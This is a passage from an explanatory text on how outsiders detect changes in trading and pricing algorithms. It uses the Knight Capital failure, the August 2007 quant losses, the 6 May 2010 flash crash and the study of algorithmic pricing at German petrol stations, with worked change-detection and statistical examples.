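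After the market opened, senior staff saw the positions growing on PMON, Knight's main risk monitor. But PMON could not halt trading and gave no automatic alerts. It also did not display the limits, so viewers had to know them already, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. The account held positions from several sources, which made the cause harder to find.

Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced report in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* that some Knight employees and exchange officials sent alarmed messages to Knight's managers within minutes. A *Wall Street Journal* report quoted on the technology site Slashdot puts the exchange's first call at about 9:35. Knight's traders and supervisors then struggled to work out which system was at fault, and the exchange called several times before deciding to cut the firm off.

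Knight left the router connected while its technicians looked for the problem, and lost an average of more than $10 million a minute. The technicians could have stopped the loss without knowing its cause, as long as they knew the router should not be trading. The SEC criticised Knight for giving its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

Staff made matters worse when they attempted a repair by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Flagged orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too, so other traders faced a second unannounced update within the hour. Returning to an earlier version is a common response to a bad update, but it is safe only if the earlier version can handle the current inputs. Knight restored the old code while its orders still used the flag in the new sense.

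### What other traders saw

Outsiders could see the trades, which soon looked abnormal. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues compared the exchange's total volume that morning with its average over the previous seven days. The table combines their figures with the times of other events.

| Time | Event | Visible outside Knight? |
|---|---|---|
| 8:01 | Error e-mails begin | No |
| 9:30 | Market opens and the unwanted trading starts | Trades only |
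| First minute | Volume is 12% above average | Yes |
| Third minute | Volume is 116% above average | Yes |
| About 9:35 | The exchange calls Knight | To the exchange |
| 9:58 | Volume peaks at about six times the average | Yes |
| 10:15 | Volume is close to average again | Yes |
| 10:41 | The exchange tells traders that it is reviewing the morning's trades | Yes |

The SEC does not say when the failed repair happened, so it is unclear how much of the growth in volume before 9:58 came from the other seven servers.

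The effect on individual stocks was larger still. In 75 stocks, Knight's executions made up more than 20% of the volume and contributed to price moves of over 5%. In 37 of those, Knight accounted for more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. If everyone else traded as usual, volume in these 37 stocks at least doubled. Molycorp, a mining company, normally traded 2.65 million shares a day, but more than 5.7 million changed hands in the first 45 minutes, according to Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak in *Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market*.

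Detecting that something had changed was therefore easy. Identifying the cause was much harder, and the outsiders' guesses varied widely:

- Several market participants told Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak that someone might have executed a whole day's orders in the opening minutes.
- Eric Hunsader of the data firm Nanex suspected a market maker (a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell) of clumsily trying a new strategy, as International Business Times' *NYSE Trading In Technical Crash; Volume Explodes* reported that day.
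- Themis Trading, a brokerage, wondered whether a program had confused its offers to buy with its offers to sell. It added that only the market maker would know and "the rest of us are just guessing".
- Nanex later found a pattern of buying at the higher quoted price and selling at the lower one, over and over, according to International Business Times' *What follows should strike you as crazy*. It proposed, in an account on TraderPlanet, that Knight had released a testing program by mistake.

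None of these guesses matched the cause the SEC published more than a year later. Many traders on the exchange floor knew that the orders came from Knight, but elsewhere this was still a rumour around lunchtime. David Lauer, a former high-frequency trader, proposed in the Senate Banking Committee's *Computerized Trading* (2013) that every quote carry an identifier, partly so that others would know whom to contact in an emergency.

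The cause of the abnormal volume mattered to anyone deciding whether to trade. Suppose heavy buying has pushed a stock from $20 to $20.80. A trader who sells at that price gains 80 cents a share if the buying is an error and the price falls back to $20, but loses $1.20 if the buyers have good news that makes the stock worth $22. Selling is profitable on average only if the chance of an error is above 60%, and a detector that reports abnormal volume does not provide that probability.

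A trader who can't judge the chance of an error can choose not to trade. Market makers have less freedom because they have to stay in the market, as Cendrowski (2012) points out in *Why Knight won't be the only one*. They can protect themselves by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices. Linn and Kapadia (2019), in *Option Spreads and the Uncertain Cost of Equity Liquidity*, found that this gap grew by as much as a third for options on the affected stocks.

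### Why a partly updated counterpart is hard to model

Seven of the eight servers initially handled their orders correctly, and most of Knight's trading did not go through SMARS. The 154 affected stocks were a small part of the market, since the NYSE alone listed more than 2,800. A firm that traded with Knight only in other stocks would have had no evidence of the fault in its own records. A model of Knight's average behaviour would not have matched the working servers or the faulty one.

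The purchasing agent from the first section would face the same difficulty if its supplier ran an agent on eight servers and replaced it on only one. Suppose the servers share the offers equally, and seven still accept 80% of €80 offers while the eighth accepts 60%. The overall acceptance rate then falls only to 77.5%. An €80 offer still earns the buyer €15.50 on average, more than the €15 from a €70 offer. But on the eighth server, an €80 offer earns €3 less on average than a €70 offer would.

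The Kullback–Leibler divergence between 77.5% and 80% is about 0.0019, compared with 0.105 for a full replacement. With the same threshold of 9.2, a CUSUM tuned to exactly this change would need almost 4,900 offers to detect it, instead of 88. If the buyer can tell which server answered, it can run a separate detector for each. The eighth server's detector raises an alarm after about 88 of that server's offers, or about 700 offers across all eight servers. The overall rate of false alarms does not rise, because each detector processes only an eighth of the offers.

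Keeping separate records for each server also improves the buyer's response to a change. A buyer that treats the change as a complete switch will discard a model that is still correct for seven offers in eight. A detector like DriftER, which requires several errors in a row, may miss the change because correct predictions about the other servers' offers keep restarting its count.

Other traders could not see Knight's servers, but they could sort the trades by stock. This fault was large enough to show in the exchange's total volume within three minutes, but a smaller one might have shown only in a stock-by-stock comparison.

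### Which trades stood and who gained

The exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, whose prices had moved at least 30% from the opening. One was Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the day before and reached $14.76. According to Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital trading malfunction spooks trading on New York Stock Exchange*, the exchange cancelled Wizzard trades at $4.68 or more, so a trader who sold at $14 lost the gain, though a sale at $4.60 stood. Exploiting a counterpart's error in such a market is risky because the exchange is most likely to cancel the most profitable trades.

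Better Markets' *Please Tell the Regulators* (2012) cites a *Wall Street Journal* article reporting that Knight wanted more trades cancelled, but the SEC held to its existing rules. Financial Planning's *Schapiro* reports that Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, saw no good reason to "socialize the losses".

Little is known about who gained from Knight's errors. WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results* puts Knight's trading loss at $457.6 million, which is about 7% of the combined value of its positions. The SEC says only that some traders got better prices because of Knight's orders and others got worse ones. The Japan Times editorial *When speed kills* (2012) asserts that other firms' programs recognised the errors and traded against Knight, but it gives no source. Gandel's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012) also says other firms' computers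 joined in, but it doesn't name any firms that profited. Goldman Sachs may have profited because it agreed to buy Knight's unwanted shares at a discount, but the reports do not give an amount.

Prices suggest that any trading against Knight was limited. *Slow-moving capital and execution costs* (Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Sağlam, 2021) found that stocks in which Knight built up large positions moved by about 4% in the direction of its trades and took a day to return. If many firms had been confident that the orders were a mistake, they would probably have pushed prices back sooner. Large investors' trading costs in these stocks stayed higher for more than a week.

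Some firms continued to avoid Knight after the faulty trading ended. Knight had told clients on the morning of the failure to send their orders elsewhere. Two days later, the large brokers TD Ameritrade and Scottrade had returned, but E*Trade had not. Volume on Knight Match, a trading system popular with high-frequency firms, fell 44% from July to August, according to Fortune's *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* (2012). These firms had reason to be cautious even after the fault was gone, because it had shown how poorly Knight controlled its updates.

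### What Rule 15c3-5 required

Knight was already legally required to prevent such failures. The SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or similar trading system. The rule's first requirements took effect in July 2011, more than a year before the failure.

| The rule's requirement | What the SEC found at Knight |
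|---|---|
| Block orders that would take the firm past a preset capital limit | Some trading groups had limits, but no firm-wide limit could stop orders automatically |
| Block duplicate orders and those with clearly wrong prices or sizes | Earlier systems had controls, but SMARS, the last step before the market, had too few |
| Keep written controls and procedures | The description was incomplete, and SMARS had no written procedure for installing code |
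| Review the controls regularly and have the chief executive certify them each year | Reviews did not consider a malfunction in SMARS, and the certificate mentioned only "processes" for complying |

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to produce live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without considering whether others could also send bad orders. It later paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

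These duties fall on the owner because it has the information and the means to act. Knight could have had a second technician check the servers, compared shares traded with shares ordered, and set its alarms to stop the router. Testing beforehand would still have left some risk because, as Cendrowski notes, the effect of new software on other firms' algorithms becomes clear only in live trading.

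Counterparts have to rely on what they can observe, but they could have known when to look, because the exchange had announced the start of its retail program. Hunsader and others soon suspected a connection. A trader has good reason to lower its alarm threshold on a day when many firms are likely to change their software, because an alarm is then more likely to be real.

Exchanges can also act on their counterparts' behalf, and they know which broker sent each order. At an SEC meeting in October 2012, an industry representative proposed a "kill switch" that would let an exchange halt a broker whose volume passed a preset threshold, according to Markets Media's *SEC addresses market technology*. Nobody would need to know what had gone wrong inside the firm. But a low threshold could cut off a broker and its customers on a busy day, and a high one would miss a fault that produced bad orders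 at an ordinary rate.

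## Two market breaks: August 2007 and 6 May 2010

Knight Capital's failure began with a change at one firm. In two earlier market breaks, many trading systems changed their behavior at about the same time, each reacting to losses or prices that the others had helped cause. In August 2007, investment funds with similar models closed similar positions within a few days. On 6 May 2010, so many trading programs stopped buying that some shares sold for a penny.

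### The strategy that failed in August 2007

The funds that lost most in 2007 were quantitative hedge funds, or "quants", which use statistical models to choose investments. Many followed long/short strategies, buying shares they expected to do well (long positions) and borrowing and selling shares they expected to do badly (short positions). If the two sides are equal, a general rise or fall in the market has little effect on the fund, and such a strategy is called market-neutral.

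Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy of this kind on US shares. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better. The position in share i on day t is:

w(i,t) = −(1/N) × [ R(i,t−1) − R(m,t−1) ]

N is the number of shares, R(i,t−1) is the share's return on the previous day and R(m,t−1) is the average of that return across all N shares. Suppose three shares returned +3%, 0% and −3% yesterday. The strategy shorts the first, buys the same amount of the third and takes no position in the second. It makes money if the third then outperforms the first.

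Such gaps often narrow, partly because a large sale pushes a share's price down for a while. The strategy buys from the hurried seller and profits when the price recovers. But if the selling continues for days, the price keeps falling after the strategy has bought, so the strategy loses money. Khandani and Lo could therefore use these losses as a sign that someone was closing a large portfolio.

The simulated strategy earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995 but only 0.15% in 2006. Both figures ignore trading costs, which would have been very large. Khandani and Lo infer that real funds borrowed more to keep their returns up as competition grew. To earn the same return in 2006 as in 1998, the strategy would have needed leverage of about 8:1, meaning $8 of long and short positions for every $1 of capital. The table shows its returns at that level and at 2:1, the usual regulatory limit.

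| August 2007 | Return at 2:1 | Return at 8:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7th | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8th | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9th | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10th | +5.92% | +23.67% |

With 2:1 leverage, the strategy's daily returns had a standard deviation of 0.52% in 2006. Wednesday's loss was more than five times that, and Friday's gain was more than eleven times. Yet the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, rose on Tuesday and Wednesday. The press reported that some of the most consistently profitable quant funds had lost 5% to 30% since the start of the month.

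### One sale and many failing models

Khandani and Lo's explanation is that the owner of at least one large market-neutral portfolio was closing it in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments. Closing such a portfolio means selling its long positions and buying back its short ones. The selling lowers the prices of shares that similar funds own, and the buying raises the prices of shares they have shorted, so those funds lose on both sides.

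Many funds held similar positions because they had searched the same historical data and found the same patterns, and many used the same commercial risk models. Khandani and Lo imagine several large funds that buy every share with an odd identification number and short every share with an even one. If one fund closes its portfolio quickly, all the others lose money, whatever the merits of the strategy.

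The other funds could see prices and their own losses, but not who was selling or why. If the patterns in their models had disappeared for good, they should close their positions. If someone was making a forced sale, prices would recover, and they should hold on or even buy more. The first days' losses fitted either explanation, just as a fall in arrivals could come from a new supplier's agent or a bad carrier.

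Past returns could not show how risky the strategy was because they included no comparable sale. David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Even one such move is practically impossible under the usual assumption that returns follow a bell curve. Khandani and Lo conclude that extreme returns were far more likely than the models assumed, or that volatility could jump. If a strategy is popular enough that its followers move prices when they leave, its returns from calm periods will understate its risk.

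### How cutting positions spread the losses

A fund with $100 million of capital and 8:1 leverage holds $800 million of positions. If it loses $4.64 million on Tuesday, its remaining $95.36 million supports only about $763 million, so it has to close about $37 million of positions to get back to 8:1. For every dollar it loses, it has to close about eight dollars of positions. Those trades move prices against other funds with the same positions, which then have to close some of their own.

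Khandani and Lo think funds cut their positions in this way on Wednesday and Thursday, some by choice and others because their lenders required it. They call these cuts "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous". By Thursday, the selling had probably spread to funds that only buy shares, and the S&P 500 fell by almost 3% that day.

The simulated returns show roughly what each response would have earned. The table shows results for a fund that had $100 million on Monday evening, before trading costs.

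| Response | Capital on Friday evening |
|---|---|
| Keep leverage at 8:1 all week | $92.6 million |
| Halve leverage on Wednesday evening | $89.2 million |
| Close everything on Wednesday evening | $84.6 million |
| Close everything on Thursday evening | $74.9 million |

Staying in worked best, but a fund could not know that on Wednesday. If Friday had repeated Thursday's loss, the fund that stayed in would have ended with $66.3 million. A fund that cared only about its average result should have stayed in, rather than take a certain $84.6 million, only if it was about 70% sure of the rebound. Halving its leverage required almost as much confidence, about 67%, but a repeat of Thursday's loss would have left the fund with more, $75.2 million.

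Lenders made this decision for some funds. A lender can demand repayment when the value of a fund's holdings falls, and exchanges reprice shares continuously. According to Khandani and Lo, investors that cut their risk during August suffered the most, while many with a longer horizon made money that month.

### How strong the evidence for a forced sale is

Friday's rebound is the best evidence that the strategy had not stopped working for good, because prices would otherwise have had little reason to return so quickly. The losses were also concentrated where a large quant fund would have been trading. Khandani and Lo ran the strategy separately on ten groups of shares, sorted by company size. Over the three days it lost between 8% and 9.4% in four of the intermediate groups, compared with 6.85% overall. A large fund would have had less reason to trade at either extreme, because very small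 companies' shares are hard to trade in bulk and the strategy earned little on those of the largest companies.

Khandani and Lo stress that their evidence is all indirect. They had no trading records from funds or brokers, and they tested one simple strategy. They could not tell whether the first sale was forced or voluntary, or whether there was only one. Several funds may have decided separately to reduce their risk at the start of August, without realising how many others held the same positions. In that case, there was no single fund whose change of behaviour a detector could have found.

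In their 2008 follow-up, subtitled *Evidence from Factors and Transactions Data*, Khandani and Lo used simulations based on individual trades to date the selling more precisely. They identified a small wave on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on 6 August, from the opening until 1:00 p.m. They also concluded that market makers temporarily withdrew capital starting on 8 August, which left fewer buyers for what the funds were selling. On this account, the main sale ended on Monday afternoon, before the first large daily loss in the 2007 simulation. A fund that reviewed only its daily results would have started looking for the cause after the original seller had finished.

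A seller can help others understand why it is selling by announcing a large trade in advance, which Khandani and Lo call a "sunshine" trade. Buyers then know that the seller needs cash and has no bad news about the companies, so they will pay a better price. But a fund in trouble may well fear that others will use the announcement to sell before it does.

### The large sale of 6 May 2010

The 2010 break lasted minutes instead of days. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published their joint findings on 30 September 2010. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* collects these findings with an earlier report and later recommendations. Share prices were already falling on 6 May, largely because of worries about Greek debt. The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was down about 1.5% by 2:00 p.m. New York time, according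 to the SEC.

At 2:32, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for its shareholdings. The E-Mini is an S&P 500 futures contract traded on CME Group's exchange in Chicago. The program set its pace at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas the same company had once taken more than five hours over a sale of this size, using methods that also considered price and time.

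Pacing a sale by volume makes sense if high volume means many buyers. On 6 May, much of the volume came from high-frequency traders, whose programs trade very fast and avoid holding large positions. They bought some of the first contracts and built up a combined position of about 3,300. Between 2:41 and 2:44, they traded nearly 140,000 contracts but sold only about 2,000 more than they bought. The price fell by about 3% in those four minutes.

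The fast traders then began passing contracts back and forth among themselves. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but their combined position grew by only about 200. Under the 9% rule, those trades alone required the program to sell about 2,400 more contracts. The program treated volume as a sign of demand, even though most of the volume no longer reflected demand.

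Offers to buy E-Minis had meanwhile shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level. Duffy (2010), CME's chairman, told the US Senate that several participants then sold 1,100 contracts in about half a second, and the price fell by 12.75 points, or about 1.2%. For less than a millisecond, the gap between the best offers to buy and sell widened from its usual 0.25 points to 6.5. This triggered an automatic safeguard at 2:45:28, which stopped trading for five seconds.

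Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause. When trading resumed, the price was three ticks (0.75 points) higher, and it rose by more than 40 points in the next three minutes, according to CME Group.

### Why buyers of individual shares disappeared

Share prices took longer to recover. Many market makers had programmed their systems to pause if prices moved beyond set limits. The fall in the E-Mini and in funds that track the index triggered many of these pauses, and each firm's staff then had to decide whether to resume trading.

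The firms gave the regulators several reasons for caution. The prices might have been data errors. Their losses and positions might exceed internal limits, or their computers might fail to keep up with the volume. Exchanges might later cancel some trades, leaving a firm that had bought one share and sold another with only half of the deal. And because so many prices had fallen together, some firms feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. The firms had detected a change within seconds but, like the traders watching Knight, could not identify its cause.

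Some firms resumed on worse terms and others withdrew. In some shares the only orders left were stub quotes, which market makers had placed at absurd prices, such as a penny, to meet a formal duty to quote. A program that sells at the best available price will accept a penny if nobody offers more. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from the security's 2:40 price. Some buyers paid as much as $100,000 a share. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, so the firms' fear of cancellation was partly justified.

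The Dow fell 573 points in the five minutes to 2:47, leaving it 9.16% below the previous day's close. By then the E-Mini had been recovering for more than a minute. Most shares were back near their earlier prices by 3:00.

### Disputes over the cause

The joint findings present the large sale as the trigger in a market already short of buyers. CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton said in a statement the next day, *Crash Cart*, that "there was no one culprit" but that the sale sent the markets "into shock" (Chilton, 2010).

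CME Group (2010) replied on 1 October that its markets had worked properly and that the sale was a legitimate hedge. The 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume. In the three and a half minutes before the low, when the price fell fastest, the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales. It sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising.

The regulators' figures match CME's on that last point. By 2:45, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, about 2,600 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 or so by 2:51, during the recovery, at about 7,000 a minute. If the sale alone had been enough to cause the crash, this faster selling should have prevented the rebound. Buyers had returned by then, which was the important difference. The sale could still have triggered the crash, because orders that a market absorbs easily when buyers are plentiful can push prices down sharply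 when buyers are scarce.

CME's percentages also understate the pressure the sale put on prices, because they measure the seller's share of trading volume. If fast traders pass a contract among themselves ten times, they add ten to the volume, but only the original sale puts a new contract on the market.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined records of every E-Mini trade on 6 May and the three preceding days, and their 2017 article reports that the most active fast traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. In the terms used here, the fast traders were stationary, so an agent that modelled them perfectly would have detected no change in them even as the market was breaking down. They had always held small positions for short periods, and this became a problem only when too few other buyers were willing to take their contracts. The market makers in individual shares,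 by contrast, switched to a different policy when their systems paused.

In *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen connect the crash with a breakdown in arbitrage, the trading that normally keeps the prices of similar assets together. Arbitrage would ordinarily have brought in buyers from the share market when the E-Mini became cheap.

In April 2015, the US Department of Justice brought 22 criminal counts against Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader working from London, according to Encyclopedia.pub. The charges included spoofing, or placing orders that the trader intends to cancel before anyone can accept them. On 6 May 2010, Sarao had placed large orders of this kind to sell E-Minis, which made it look as if more people wanted to sell than did. The CFTC argued that this contributed to the crash. CME Group (2015) restated its view that the futures market had not caused the crash, but offered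 to review any new information.

Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. His plea does not establish how much he contributed to the crash. He had switched off his spoofing program by about 2:40, five minutes before the E-Mini reached its low, and he had used similar methods on many other days without a comparable crash. False orders could have made other programs more cautious and so reduced the number of buyers, but so could the day's real bad news.

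### Private pauses and shared halts

A pause is a reasonable fallback for one firm. If its data are wrong or it has missed important news, pausing avoids a large loss, and at worst the firm gives up a few minutes' profit. Pausing becomes harmful when many firms do it together. Suppose ten firms are each willing to buy 1,000 shares a minute and sellers want to sell 6,000. If one firm pauses, the others can still buy 9,000 and the price hardly moves. If all ten have set their systems to pause after a 5% fall, none of them will be buying after a fall of that size, and the next sale goes to a stub quote.

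Different limits may not solve the problem. After five of the ten firms pause, the other five can buy only 5,000 of the 6,000 shares on offer. The price falls further and reaches the next firm's limit. As others leave, each remaining firm also has to buy more of what is for sale, which makes leaving more attractive. The ten firms could reduce the danger by buying less instead of stopping. If each cut its purchases by 30%, they could still buy 7,000 shares a minute. But no firm can do this alone, and a firm that keeps buying while the rest pause takes the largest risk.

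Khandani and Lo describe a similar difficulty with borrowing. All funds would be safer if they agreed to use less leverage, but each could then earn more by breaking the agreement. Because funds keep their positions secret, the others would struggle to notice a breach.

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on similar AI models could take similar positions and react alike under stress. Ten firms whose agents ran on the same model might then behave like the ten firms with the same 5% limit, even if each had written its own instructions. The committee did not report a case in which AI agents had caused a crash.

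A shared halt stops sellers as well as buyers. When many firms pause privately, other people's sell orders keep arriving and trade at whatever prices remain. During a shared halt, nobody can sell for a penny, and no buyer has to be the first to return and face all the selling. Everyone also knows that the others have stopped and when trading will resume.

A shared halt has to cover everywhere people can trade. On 6 May, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while other exchanges continued, so sellers could send their orders elsewhere. The market-wide circuit breakers then in force would have stopped trading everywhere, but they did not apply because the Dow had fallen by less than 10%. After 2:30 p.m., even a 10% fall would not have triggered them. CME Group urged regulators to adopt the same price limits and brief pauses across all share markets and to abolish stub quotes.

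CME credits the five-second halt with bringing buyers back. The timing supports this, since the E-Mini began to recover at the halt while individual shares, which had no shared halt, kept falling. But this is one event without a proper comparison. Exchanges halt trading after unusually large price moves, and prices often rebound after such moves anyway, as the quants' positions did in 2007 without a halt.

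Later experience with trading pauses is mixed. From June 2010, US exchanges began to pause trading in an individual share after a sharp move. On 24 August 2015, they paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of assets that trade like a single share. Encyclopedia.pub describes the new rules as inadequate that day, because the prices of many such funds seemed to diverge from the value of their holdings. The pauses may have contributed, because a trader cannot easily work out what a fund is worth, or protect a position in it, when some of the shares it holds are not trading.

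A trading halt can speed up a fall, as happened in China in January 2016. Under a new rule, a 5% drop in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes and a 7% drop closed the market for the day. The index reached both limits on the first day of the rule and again three days later, each time hitting 7% within minutes of trading resuming. Investors who expected the market to close had good reason to sell first. The regulator suspended the rule after four trading days. A five-second pause gives sellers much less reason to rush, because they can trade again almost immediately.

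## Pricing software at German petrol stations

Economists who studied German petrol stations had three years of data, whereas the trading firms of 2007 and 2010 had only days or minutes to work out why prices had changed. Like the firms, though, the economists could see only the prices, not the reasons for them. German stations must report every price change within a minute, and websites and apps publish the prices, so rivals can see them too. According to trade publications, pricing software based on machine learning became widely available to these stations in 2017, but no public record showed which stations used it.

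Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred which stations had adopted pricing software from changes in how they set prices, then measured how their margins changed (the pump price minus tax and the wholesale cost of the fuel). Adoption raised margins only at stations with competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software.

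*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), by two of the study's co-authors, summarises the final version for a competition-law journal. An earlier working paper with the same title (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes the tests in more detail but uses slightly different measures.

### Finding the week when a station changed

The working paper covers 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. For each station and week, it calculates three measures:

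- the number of price changes a day
- the average size of a price change
- the time the station takes to change its price after its nearest rival does.

The final version keeps the first and third measures and adds how strongly a station's prices respond to crude oil prices and to local weather. Sellers of pricing software advertise that it reacts quickly to market conditions, so new software should change measures like these.

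Nobody knew when a given station might have adopted, so the researchers used the Quandt likelihood ratio test, which searches for a break at an unknown date. For each candidate week τ, it fits this equation to one measure y at one station:

y(t) = α + β D(t) + γ X(t) + error

D(t) is 0 before week τ and 1 from then on, so β is the size of the jump. X(t) is the price of crude oil, which could change a station's behaviour without any new software. The F-statistic F(τ) measures how much better the equation fits with a jump than without one. The week with the largest F(τ) is the best candidate for the break. The search leaves out the first and last 15% of weeks, because estimating a jump requires data from before and after it.

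That leaves about 110 candidate weeks, and random variation could look like a break in any of them. The largest F-statistic across those weeks must therefore exceed 8.68 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with about 3.9 for a single week chosen in advance.

This test uses the whole record, unlike CUSUM, which processes observations as they arrive. It is therefore suitable for a researcher dating a change years later, but not for a rival that has to set today's price.

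### Why two measures had to break together

Almost every station had a significant break in at least one measure. The number of price changes broke at 12,919 of the 13,022 stations tested, and response time at 5,227 of 5,646. At the 5% level, chance alone would have produced only about 650 breaks in the first measure, so most of the breaks were probably real changes. But a station can also change its prices more often because of a new manager or a new competitor. Counting any single break as adoption of pricing software would have classified nearly every station as an adopter.

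They therefore required the best-candidate breaks in at least two measures to fall within four weeks of each other. New software should change several habits at once, while unrelated causes usually act at different times. If two measures each break once at unrelated random dates in the 110 weeks, the dates fall within four weeks of each other only about 8% of the time.

Adding measures weakens this protection, because any matching pair is enough. With three measures that break at random, the chance of a match rises to about 23%, and with four to about 41%. If every measure broke once at every station tested in the working paper, coincidence alone would produce roughly 1,900 adopters. The actual number was 3,323, well above that estimate, so many of the breaks probably did have a common cause, but the list of adopters may still include many coincidences.

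The rule also misses real adopters. A station that installed software before 2016 shows no break. If new software immediately makes a station change its prices more often but takes six months to learn to respond faster, the two breaks will be too far apart to count. The test also keeps only the strongest break in each measure, so a large change in 2018 can hide a smaller one in 2017. The working paper could measure response time only for stations with a rival of another brand within a kilometre, so isolated stations had fewer chances to qualify.

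The 3,323 adopters made up about a fifth of all stations, and the share in the final version is also about 20%. Over half of the working paper's adoption dates fell in the spring or summer of 2017. Stations with a break in the number of price changes went from about six changes a day to nine, and those with a break in response time responded about ten minutes faster, in 54 minutes on average.

### Evidence from outside the price data

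The dates fit an advertisement in the December 2017 issue of the German trade magazine *Tankstop*. It said that software from the Danish company a2i Systems had been available to stations since that summer. However, a2i told the researchers that it had never been active in Germany. Harrington (2024) nevertheless writes that its software "was widely adopted" there. Stations could have adopted similar products from other companies, but a2i's denial removes the most specific outside evidence for the date.

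The clustering in 2017 is weaker evidence than it looks, because anything that affected the whole country would also produce breaks at about the same time. A later German rule on fuel prices shows how large such effects can be. Researchers at the Düsseldorf Institute for Competition Economics and ZEW Mannheim report that the daily cycle shrank from seven or eight price spikes to a single rise at midday after the rule took effect. A test that looks for breaks in the number of price changes and the speed of response could classify thousands of stations as adopters the week the rule took effect, even if none had new software.

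A station that was only reacting to a rival's adoption might also look like an adopter. The working paper's evidence suggests this was uncommon. Of nearly 1,300 postcodes with exactly two stations, about 390 had one adopter and only about 100 had two. In about 30 of the postcodes with two adopters, both stations appeared to adopt in the same month. Copying is most likely in these cases, but excluding them did not change the main results.

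### What happened to margins

The table compares the estimates in the working paper with those in the final version.

| Stations or markets | Working paper, 2021 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| All adopters | Margins up 9% | Margins up about 15% |
| Adopters with no rival in their postcode | No clear change in average margin | Much weaker effect than at stations with rivals |
| Small markets where only some stations adopt | No clear change | No increase |
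| Small markets where every station adopts | Up 38% | Up almost 40% |

Small markets are those with two stations in the working paper and two or three in the final version. The average margin was a little over 8 cents a litre, so the 9% increase was about 0.8 cents and the 38% increase about 3.2 cents. The estimate for fully adopting markets has varied. It was 28% in an earlier version that Assad posted in 2020 and 30% in a 2024 MSI webinar by one of the authors. All these estimates are increases, but the size of the effect is much less certain than any one of them suggests.

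Even before they adopted the software, adopters were in more densely populated areas and had more competitors than other stations, and they may also have had better managers. A simple comparison that allowed for fixed differences between stations showed almost no effect on margins. The researchers thought this understated the true effect, since stations might adopt just when local conditions were changing.

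They therefore used an instrumental variable, one that affects whether a station adopts but should not affect its margins in any other way. Their instrument was the share of the brand's other stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters can train staff and subsidise equipment, and it is unlikely to base a national decision on conditions at one station. When this share rose by 10 percentage points, a station's chance of adopting rose by about 6.5 points. The estimated effect of adoption is then based only on changes in margin that go along with adoption by the brand's other stations.

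This fails if headquarters changed something else at the same time. A brand that told all its stations to reprice more often and charge more would produce breaks across its network and higher margins without any new software. The researchers also used local broadband quality, which should not depend on a brand's pricing policy, as an instrument and found similar but somewhat larger effects. The results for stations without rivals also help, because a brand-wide price rise should have raised their margins too. But the estimate for those stations, 0.3 cents a litre with a standard error of 0.5, is too imprecise to rule out a rise as large as the 0.9 cents at stations with rivals.

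Assad and colleagues describe their estimates as lower bounds because the test probably misses some adopters and counts them as non-adopters. That reasoning holds for a simple comparison of the two groups, but not necessarily for an instrumental-variable estimate. Suppose a brand's support raises true adoption by 50 percentage points and average margins by 0.5 cents. The effect of adoption is then 0.5/0.5 = 1 cent. If the test misses 40% of adopters, it records a rise of only 30 points, and the estimated effect becomes 0.5/0.3, or about 1.7 cents. Errors in identifying adopters could therefore have made the published effect too large.

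### How margins rose

In markets where both stations adopted pricing software, margins did not clearly rise for about a year. The estimated increase in the working paper was 0.6 cents a litre in the first six months, 1.2 cents in the next six and 3.9 cents after that. The last figure has a standard error of 1.8 cents, and few markets had two adopters for long enough to measure it well. The figures therefore fit a gradual rise from the start about as well as a year's delay followed by a jump.

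Either pattern counts against the idea that the software was simply bad at competing, because margins should then have been high from the beginning and perhaps fallen as it learned. Once both stations had adopted the software, the chance that one would respond to the other's price cut with its own within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points, but they became no quicker to follow price increases. In markets without adopters, the station that usually charged more undercut the other on about 10% of days, and this almost stopped when both adopted.

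The researchers interpret this as tacit collusion, in which competitors keep prices high without an agreement because each has learned that the other will match any cut. They also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the firms. A critical review, *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), rated the 2020 version of the study as "weak positive" evidence. That seems fair for the claim of collusion, since the researchers could not observe the software or confirm that any particular station used it.

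### How a rival might misread an update

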